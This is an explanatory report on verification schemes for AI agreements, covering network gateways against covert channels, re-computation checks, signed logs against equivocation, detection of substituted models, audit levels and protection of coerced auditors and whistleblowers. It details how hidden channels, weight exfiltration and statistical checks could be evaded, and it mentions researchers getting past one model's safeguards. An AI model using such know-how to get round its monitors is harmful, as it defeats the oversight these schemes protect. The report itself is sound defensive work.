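Even correct hashes sent to the Verifier could carry a message in their timing or in the shape of the light pulses. They therefore pass through a device the Prover controls, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back and resends the hashes on its own schedule. This device could alter the hashes before they reach the Verifier, so another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the hash processor, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

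**Jointly generated random numbers.** The Prover's outgoing traffic needs cleaning as well, because a sender can choose some fields in the packet headers freely and could hide messages there. A component called an active warden overwrites these fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. It can set padding to zero, but other fields need unpredictable values to keep connections secure. If one side picked those values, it could use them as a code. So the Prover's device picks a random number $a$ and the Verifier's device picks $b$. Each sends the other a commitment to its number, and only then do both reveal them. The warden uses

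$$r = a \oplus b,$$

where $\oplus$ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If either number is truly random, so is $r$, and because of the commitments neither side can choose its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare long lists of these values in advance, and the warden uses them in order. Each side can then check through its own splitter that every packet carries the right value, so neither has to trust the warden.

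**Evaluators that must agree.** At this stage the Verifier holds only hashes. *A system overview*, a working draft by the same lead author, lets the Verifier challenge a hash, and the Prover then submits the matching data to an evaluation facility inside its own data centre. Two computers there, one from each side, would be enough in principle, but the draft recommends at least three, with the third from an outside party. They should come from different supply chains and share little code, since a common flaw could defeat all of them. Splitters feed each computer the same inputs, and no verdict leaves the room unless all the outputs match. The Verifier's computer can therefore block a false pass. If it tried to smuggle out a secret, its output would not match that of the Prover's computer and would be blocked. Any disagreement starts an investigation. A dishonest computer could still leak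 one bit each time it deliberately disagreed, so the draft limits the number of disagreements.

**Re-computation hardware that never receives the expected answer.** To repeat an AI computation at a practical speed, the evaluators need powerful accelerators, which are too complex to secure. The draft therefore puts a small, simple device in charge of each accelerator. This device gives the accelerator the recorded inputs but not the recorded output, then compares the accelerator's result with that output. A compromised accelerator that had the recorded output could just copy it. Without it, the accelerator can pass only by doing the computation correctly, though it could still raise a false alarm by returning a wrong answer.

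The trusted device can be very small. A prototype from an earlier project, TrustGuard, checked a processor's work before releasing any output, and its logic took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that a device that small is correct, which they can't do for an AI accelerator.

### What this design still assumes

The gateway must be the only way for data to leave the building. The Prover controls the site and could bypass the gateway with a hidden transmitter or a signal on the power line. Cankaya and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. *A system overview* assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap cabling, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Sensors would detect radio and acoustic signals and send the Verifier only an alarm. The draft aims to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second, because reducing them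 to zero is much harder.

The evaluation facility needs stricter protection. The Verifier's programmable computers handle weights and customer data there, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. But the facility may need only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

The design also needs repeatable computation, because the Prover can hide information in any small mismatches that the evaluators tolerate. With the best published checks, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token remain. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

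$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second}.$$

That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the Prover controls every answer, but the leak is far larger than the others that the gateway leaves open. For example, a Prover that hid information in faked hardware failures could send about 1,000 bits a day without raising the normal failure rate. Sending the same model at that rate would take roughly 20 million years.

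Exact repetition would remove most of this gap, but the Prover would have to record the hardware type, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and the number of requests in each batch. One reader of the working draft objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software breaks exact repetition, and that any update can introduce one. The reader added that the burden would drive both permitted and forbidden work to unmonitored machines. The draft's author replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model does so even when batches vary. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. The author suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are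 ready.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. The Prover has to keep everything the gateway hashed. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit at about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The design would leave two gaps even with perfect repetition. It does not limit hidden messages in the data that enters the data centre, since users can type anything. It also cannot stop a secret computation whose useful result is only a few bits long. To detect such a computation, the Verifier would need additional evidence of how busy the chips were.

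### What engineers have built and tested

The double-blind evaluations are the only system discussed here that has protected real secrets on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial in 2024, between Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used only public material. The model was GPT-2, and the test set had five rows. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code reviews have replaced computing power as the main bottleneck. They have not yet extended the method to models that need many machines.

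Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Most of its parts do exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 tapping devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network, and researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably need a warden with its logic wired into the hardware, which no one has made. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

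Amodo's single-rack pilot is closer to a working system. The company is still studying whether passive splitters work at the highest link speeds inside AI data centres. It has also begun experiments with memory wiping, in which the Verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for samples to show that nothing else is stored there.

Amodo also grades the field's progress, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the grades. Re-computation algorithms have advanced considerably, but the security of the re-computation servers, the reporting of results, tap installation and physical security are all "not on track". Attack tests on re-computation have not started.

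Lucid wants to close part of this gap within 18 months. It plans to install monitoring equipment on two servers, which hold 16 H100 chips in total, at the research institute that hosts its test site and runs live workloads there. The system would check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. It would rely on chip attestation to identify the model, so it would share the weaknesses of present chips, but a separate device would check the attestation against power and network measurements. Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10% and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips.

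There are no results yet, and Lucid says that the system is not fit for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. The most useful part may be the division of labour, in which the institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the two must agree on publication rules before testing begins. The attacks will include physical tampering, which Intel's and AMD's guarantees do not cover.

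## Participants who are shown false evidence

Monitoring equipment can withstand every attack and still give a wrong verdict if it receives false evidence. An auditor who relies on that verdict is a deceived participant. The deceiver can show every participant the same false evidence, or show different participants different evidence, which is called equivocation. Participants can expose equivocation by comparing what they were shown, but if they were all shown the same false evidence, they will find no conflict and become more confident in that evidence.

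### Three auditors and one fingerprint

Suppose a company offers its new model for testing to three auditors, A, B and C. It sends each auditor a signed hash of the model's weights, and each tests a copy with that hash. The company also has a weaker model that would look safer in the tests. Let $h_D$ be the hash of the deployed model and $h_W$ the hash of the weaker one.

| Hashes sent to A, B and C | Result of comparing them | What the auditors tested |
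|---|---|---|
| $h_D$, $h_D$, $h_D$ | All match | The deployed model |
| $h_D$, $h_D$, $h_W$ | C's hash differs | A and B tested the deployed model, C the weaker one |
| $h_W$, $h_W$, $h_W$ | All match | The weaker model |

When C's hash differs, the auditors have contradictory signed statements that they can show to anyone, but they still don't know which hash belongs to the deployed model. A majority vote gives the right answer here, but it would give the wrong one if the company had sent $h_W$ to two auditors. The mismatch may also have an innocent explanation, since companies keep several versions of a model and even compressing one changes its hash. Each hash should therefore come with a statement of which version it covers and when customers used that version.

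The auditors cannot tell three copies of $h_W$ from three copies of $h_D$, and adding more auditors would not help. They need evidence from the machines that serve customers. If those machines attest that they are running $h_D$, the false fingerprint no longer matches. The auditors could also take a sample of real customer requests from a network tap and run them on the model they tested. The weaker model would give answers that differ from the recorded ones, provided that the machine rerunning the requests never receives the recorded answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name testing the correct model as one of the main difficulties when states evaluate each other's AI, and propose a similar comparison with the deployed model. Auditors have to repeat this check because the company can change the deployed model after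 passing it.

### How observers catch equivocation

Three auditors can compare three hashes over the phone, but a scheme that runs for years may produce millions of records, and its participants need a way to confirm that they all see the same ones.

They can start with an append-only log, which transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* defines as a log in which nobody can delete or change data, and new data can only go at the end. The operator hashes the entries into a tree, as in the commitments described earlier, and signs the root together with the number of entries. The signed result is called a tree head. An auditor who receives a fingerprint asks for proof that it is in the tree, and rejects the fingerprint if the proof fails.

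An operator could still break the rule and rewrite old entries, so observers also ask for proof that the log has only grown. Suppose that the log had four entries on Monday and has six on Tuesday. An observer kept Monday's root, $R_4$. On Tuesday the operator sends the new root, $R_6$, and the combined hash of entries five and six, $h_{56}$. The observer checks that

$$R_6 = H(R_4 \,\|\, h_{56}).$$

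If the operator had changed entry two overnight, the first four entries would no longer hash to $R_4$. The operator could then pass the check only by finding two different inputs with the same hash. Checking logs of other sizes takes a few more hashes, but the number stays small even for millions of entries.

This proof only connects tree heads that the same observer has seen. An operator could keep one log for auditor A and another for auditor B, and both would only ever grow. The auditors therefore have to exchange tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove equivocation. If the numbers of entries differ, the auditors ask for proof that the shorter log grew into the longer one, which a dishonest operator cannot supply. An operator who has split the log must maintain both versions and keep the two audiences from ever comparing them.

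Showing a participant false evidence is easier if the attacker controls the participant's internet connection. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that such an attacker can block access to honest log servers and may never be detected. An inspector in a data centre who has only the host's connection is vulnerable in the same way.

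Independent witnesses can compare an authority's statements before anyone accepts them. The authority sends each new statement to a group of witnesses, who check that it doesn't contradict what they have already signed before signing it. The inspector accepts only statements with enough of these cosignatures, which she can check offline. To deceive her, an attacker would need the authority's secret key and the keys of enough witnesses. Without the witnesses' keys, the attacker would have to show the false statement to honest witnesses, who can publish it.

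Syta and colleagues built a prototype, CoSi, and tested it with up to 33,000 witnesses. It collected cosignatures from about 8,000 witnesses in roughly two seconds, with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds. CoSi passes the signatures up a tree of witnesses and combines them into one, typically of less than 100 bytes. Collecting them one at a time became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to an existing log server took a 315-line change. With more than 3,000 witnesses checking every entry, a colluding group of up to 1,000 could not equivocate.

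An AI monitoring scheme is unlikely to need thousands of witnesses. A few dozen auditors, universities and government agencies could simply attach their signatures one after another, a method Syta and colleagues consider practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses.

A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs digital signatures, observed that cosigning fails if the person accepting a statement and the person monitoring the log trust entirely different witnesses. The log could then show each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. A scheme should therefore name some witnesses that all its participants trust.

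Even perfect cosigning guarantees only that many parties saw a statement and did not immediately find an error in it. If the company falsely logged $h_W$ as the hash of its deployed model, 8,000 honest witnesses would still cosign it.

Deployment also lags far behind research. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists two running test witnesses and a production witness from transparency.dev's team that is still under construction.

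### DigiNotar and the public logs that followed

The best-known deployed logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority on its list. In 2011 an intruder took over the servers of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued certificates for sites that had never asked for them.

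*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the DigiNotar breach. The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. Someone used one of them, for Google's sites, to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. This was equivocation, because these users saw a different certificate for Google than the rest of the world did.

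The intruder deceived DigiNotar as well. The company noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it kept most of its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing.

DigiNotar also kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). It admitted the breach only after someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a warning about the certificate and posted about it on a forum. A browser can give such a warning if it carries its own copy of the keys a site should use, and Syta and colleagues note that some browsers carry one for google.com. The intruder couldn't alter the browser's copy, which exposed a fraud that DigiNotar had missed in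 its own records.

The breach led to certificate transparency, a system of public, append-only logs run by several independent organisations. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed a promise to include it. The owner of a website can search the logs for certificates they never requested, but the logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate.

In September 2015 Google learned that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without its permission. SecurityWeek reported that the certificate had turned up in the public certificate logs. Chrome had required logging for that class of certificate since January. Symantec audited itself and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google then found several more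 with the logs and "a few minutes of work". A second audit by Symantec found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. This is a good reason not to let a Prover in AI monitoring decide how far to investigate its own records.

Logging also failed to give timely warning in a more recent case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare runs logs itself and alerts its customers to false certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), it acknowledged that its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, that it had too little filtering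 to keep up with the volume, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains. It called the detection "a lucky one", since most software that uses the service does not require logging and Fina could have left the certificates out. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse.

Certificate transparency is also weaker against equivocation than a log with cosigning. According to Syta and colleagues, an attacker could defeat it with the keys of one certificate authority and two log servers. Browsers check a log's promise to include a certificate, whereas users of newer logs check proof that the entry is there. The cryptography engineer Valsorda cites Google's Go Checksum Database as one such newer log, which records a hash for every version of the software packages that programmers download.

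Browsers may get a similar check for a different reason. Quantum-resistant signatures are large, and Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes work to reduce the burden they place on connections that require certificate transparency. Under the proposed replacement, an authority would sign a single tree head that might cover millions of certificates (The Hacker News, 2026).

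A public log of model fingerprints could work in much the same way. Anyone who read the log could expose a company that gave two regulators different hashes for one model. The scheme would be useful only if companies had to log every model before using it and someone were responsible for reading the entries.

### More signers, same screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required approval from at least three people, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The signers were honest and thought they were approving a routine internal transfer. Attackers had altered the web interface that displayed the request, so the signers' approvals gave the attackers control of the wallet.

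Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers saw the same false display, with the correct address and URL, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*. Comparing screens would therefore have reassured them. Each request also appears on the hardware device that holds the signing key, but according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transfer without checking its full details there. Bybit also used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals, but a transaction that authorised people have approved can look normal.

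A simple model explains why extra signers add so little. Suppose the shared display hides a bad request with probability $c$. When the display is accurate, each signer independently overlooks the problem with probability $p$. If all $n$ signers must approve, a bad request gets through with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

Suppose all signers share a display that fails with probability $c = 1\%$, and each signer independently errs with probability $p = 10\%$ when the display works. The probability that every signer is wrong is about 1.1% with three signers and still 1.0% with ten, because adding signers who use the same display cannot bring it below $c$. If one of the three signers uses a separate display, which also fails 1% of the time but independently of the first, the probability falls to about 0.2%. The separate display therefore reduces the risk far more than seven extra signers would.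 These figures are only illustrative, and the benefit disappears if the two displays share software that an attacker can alter.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers recalculate the transaction's hash with a separate program on a separate, secure computer, then compare it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware device. Auditors can check a model's fingerprint the same way. Each should compute the hash from the weights with its own software, and at least one should get evidence of what customers use through a channel the Prover does not supply.

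### Substituted models

Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that sell indirect access to well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They tested 24 models offered by three of these services. Eleven failed a check designed to recognise a model by its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

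The result suggests that expert users can easily accept the wrong model. It is not evidence that AI developers mislead their auditors, because the sellers were mostly anonymous, with no verifiable company behind them. Zhang and colleagues caution that their check can support a claim about a model's identity but cannot prove it, and that a pass in one period does not cover later requests.

Recognising a model from its text alone is difficult. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), classifiers trained to tell full-precision models from compressed versions did no better than guessing. A provider could also equivocate, serving the genuine model to anyone who looks like an auditor and a cheaper one to everyone else. Auditors can counter this by testing real customer traffic.

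Tests have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the fact that honest providers run the same model with different settings. A changed setting tends to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model leaves individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The tester therefore runs the claimed model and calculates for each answer

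$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ measures how surprising the token at position $t$ is to the claimed model, $H_t$ is the surprise expected there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The method adjusts one setting, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), until the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

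When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Results were uneven when the substitute was closely related to the claimed model. With ordinary user settings, it caught a model's previous release 69% of the time when an outside company served that release, but never when the developer's own platform did, even with 400 requests. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model the test would have to run on the company's premises or in a sealed environment.

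Auditors could link an answer to a model more reliably if each answer came with proof of the weights that produced it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights. However, current sealed environments are generally impractical for the largest models. Cryptographic proofs of the computation have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself, although researchers have been narrowing that gap.

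### Selected records and levels of assurance

A company can also mislead auditors with genuine records. If it runs a safety evaluation ten times and hands over only the most favourable run, every hash and signature will be correct, and all three auditors will receive the same file and agree about it. One defence is to make the company log each evaluation before it starts, so that a missing result leaves a visible gap, but this doesn't reveal evaluations the company never logs.

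Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which they call portfolio blindness. An audit may correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that staff use internally. The paper recommends that auditors choose their own random samples from the logs and account for how the company uses its computing power, which could reveal models they have never seen. It also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper says the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

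The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit if the company may have tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Duration | What it can catch | What it can miss | Estimated readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | Already possible |
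| AAL-2 | Months | Cherry-picked results and practices that depart from policy | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

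At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examine is the one customers use, partly with statistical signatures. They also assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The check is therefore useful for detecting a model that changed after the audit, but the *API-TAIL* results suggest that a company could get a closely related model past a purely statistical test. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several audit teams with no shared dependencies, a protection that Bybit's signers lacked.

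Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4 because Lucid Computing has allowed 18 months just to equip and test two servers.

Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is closest to AAL-1. The pilot could still reveal dangerous capabilities or careless safeguards, but it could not rule out that OpenAI had hidden something. Transluce has the right to disclose which requests OpenAI refused, so readers could at least learn what Transluce was unable to examine.

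## Participants who act under pressure

A coerced auditor signs a false verdict even though she has the evidence for a correct one, because someone can take away her job, her access or her liberty. Better evidence would not help her, but protection from whoever is threatening her would, as would a position in which signing a false verdict would achieve nothing.

### Who can press whom

| Who presses | Whom | With what | What they can demand |
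|---|---|---|---|
| A government | Companies in its territory | Legal orders, licences, export controls, contracts | Hide a training run, sign a false attestation, leak a rival's secrets, stay silent about the order |
| A client | The auditor it pays or lets in | Fees, access, the next contract | Sign a softened report, stay silent about a finding |
| An employer | Its staff | Dismissal, lawsuits, lost equity | Hide records, sign false declarations, stay silent with inspectors |
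| An intelligence service | Its nationals among the inspectors | Careers, loyalty, threats to relatives | Leak what they see, hide equipment on site |

Some of this pressure is legitimate. A government may have good reason to stop the sale of a dangerous model, and an employer may dismiss someone who really did leak secrets. A participant counts as coerced only if the pressure makes it break the scheme's rules, so the rules should specify in advance what happens when a legal order conflicts with them.

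Auditors rarely need to be threatened to feel pressure. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes for another contract knows which findings the company would not welcome. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. People who move between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from an auditor who gave in to pressure.

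Even if someone else paid, the company would still control access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI but can't assess its models unless OpenAI lets it in. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also depends on companies for access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. British officials feared that US companies were deferring to Washington, but the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Anthropic gave no explanation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone pressured Anthropic. A legal right to test models would stop companies from refusing access, but their governments could still block it.

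### One adversary or many witnesses

Designers disagree about whether to count a company as separate from its government. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that the two collude. It makes the same assumption on the Verifier's side, because the Verifier's companies might help steal the Prover's secrets. Baker and colleagues take the possibility of collusion seriously but also look for honest evidence from people who work for the Prover and its suppliers.

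The main advantage of assuming a single adversary is that the scheme does not depend on anyone's courage. A secret order to a chipmaker changes nothing if the Verifier never relied on the chipmaker's word. But the Verifier then needs much more equipment of its own, and it cannot rely on an audit by a firm in the Prover's country, however careful the firm was. Treating companies and employees as witnesses is cheaper and could start now. This approach fails if the state can silence or coach them, and a hostile state could also plant a false witness.

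Relations between Anthropic and the US government fit neither assumption well. In 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company it had given that label, and the two were still in a legal battle in July. Yet Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

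The choice can follow the same rule as for employees' assurances. A company's assurance should not be enough to clear its home state, but its report of a violation there is a reason to investigate.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both versions. The order used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic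 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

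The US government feared that foreign military or intelligence agencies would misuse Anthropic's advanced AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had lifted its controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

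If a treaty had promised foreign evaluators continuous access, the order would have forced Anthropic to break it that same evening, though nobody has shown that the company broke a monitoring rule by complying. Chatham House notes that the restrictions also applied to allies and to safety institutes outside the United States. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of receiving the offer.

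The order was easy to notice because Anthropic published its objections the same day and its customers lost the product. An order to leave one training run out of a log would be much harder to notice. To help reveal compelled acts, a scheme can require reports on a fixed schedule, so that a missing report raises questions even if the company is not allowed to explain it. It can also require companies to log any government demand that affects their duties. If a government forces a supplier to sign a false statement, witness cosigning ensures that outsiders see the statement before anyone relies on it, although they may not recognise it as false.

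Companies should have to log informal requests too, because a company that saw what happened to Anthropic might well treat a request as an order. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month. Sobhan writes that it did so in response to a government request, while Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release.

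### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in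 to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak openly about safety.

The other two cases involve different facts. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) relays both statements. It is an opinion piece with two co-authors and is sharply critical of OpenAI.

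The public evidence does not show whose account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, the company enforced an ordinary confidentiality policy. Even so, an employee who hears that METR's point of contact lost his job will probably be more careful about what she tells METR. So a scheme that relies on staff talking to auditors needs written limits that the company, the auditor and the staff all know beforehand. Apollo's pilot has such limits, but they allow OpenAI to be brought into the conversation, so an employee who wants to report OpenAI itself needs another route.

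### Reporting channels that an employer cannot watch

Baker and colleagues describe such a route for whistleblowers whom their state is trying to suppress. Ordinary private communication tools, such as Tor, do not protect someone who works under a camera or on a computer that the employer has tampered with. The paper therefore proposes in-person meetings in a building that the Verifier secures.

An employee who chose to go there would reveal that she had something to report. The rules would therefore require the Prover to send relevant staff on regular visits of equal length, whether or not they had anything to report. Sending everyone would be impractical at companies such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, so visits would focus on the people most likely to know of a violation. The Prover might send impostors or leave out people who should be sent. The Verifier could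 check identities against publication records and test whether visitors know what their jobs require. Any visitor could also report the deception.

Many employees won't know whether what they have seen is a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them compare it with what their employer declared. The Prover would load the declarations onto a computer in a jointly guarded room. Representatives of both sides would watch the employee, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. The Verifier would learn that she had read the declarations but would not see their contents, and the Prover would not know which entries she had looked at.

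The Prover also needs protection, because a Verifier could use these meetings to extract trade secrets. The two sides would agree on which questions the Verifier may ask and what staff may disclose. Staff could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not remove model weights, data or code. They would know the permitted questions, so they could tell their employer if the Verifier pressed them for more. A similar agreed list might also have clarified what OpenAI's researchers could say to METR.

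Money and a safe place to live may persuade more people to come forward. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million. Awards range from 10% to 30% of the fines a tip helped bring in, so those tips contributed to at least $2 billion in fines. Rewards also tempt people to invent accusations, so a scheme should pay only after an accusation is independently confirmed. Baker and colleagues list asylum as a possible incentive. It may matter more than money to someone whose own government is the violator.

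None of this works reliably against a state that confines a violation to a few loyal people, and automation may leave fewer people to question. Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that replace engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would become another potential witness.

### What coercion-resistant voting offers

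Designers of electronic elections have studied how a person can only appear to obey a threat. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson give each voter a secret credential, which she encrypts and submits with her ballot. A voter under threat can hand over a fake credential that the coercer cannot distinguish from the real one, and later vote in private with the real one. The election authorities, who jointly hold the decryption key, shuffle the ballots, compare the encrypted credentials with the encrypted voter roll, and discard invalid ballots without learning who cast them.

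The method assumes that the voter received her real credential unobserved, that she can vote through an anonymous channel at some point, and that the coercer controls too few of the authorities to break the secrecy. A monitoring scheme could meet the first condition by issuing credentials during the visits just described.

An inspector could then have two signing keys, one real and one for use under duress. If an official stood over her and demanded a pass, she would sign with the duress key, and the scheme would secretly ignore the verdict. But if an inspection team arrived the day after she supposedly signed a pass, the official would suspect her. Elections hide individual votes by publishing only totals over many ballots, whereas a site may have only three inspectors.

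Random inspections would give her some cover. Suppose that the official thinks there is a 10% chance that she disobeyed, that a duress signal always leads to an inspection, and that inspections otherwise happen at random with probability $b$. Once a team arrives, he should put the chance that she disobeyed at

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9b}.$$

His suspicion jumps to 69% if random inspections are rare ($b = 5\%$), but rises only to 18% if $b = 50\%$. The same calculation applies to an employee who reports a violation, so protecting informants requires many inspections that were not prompted by a report.

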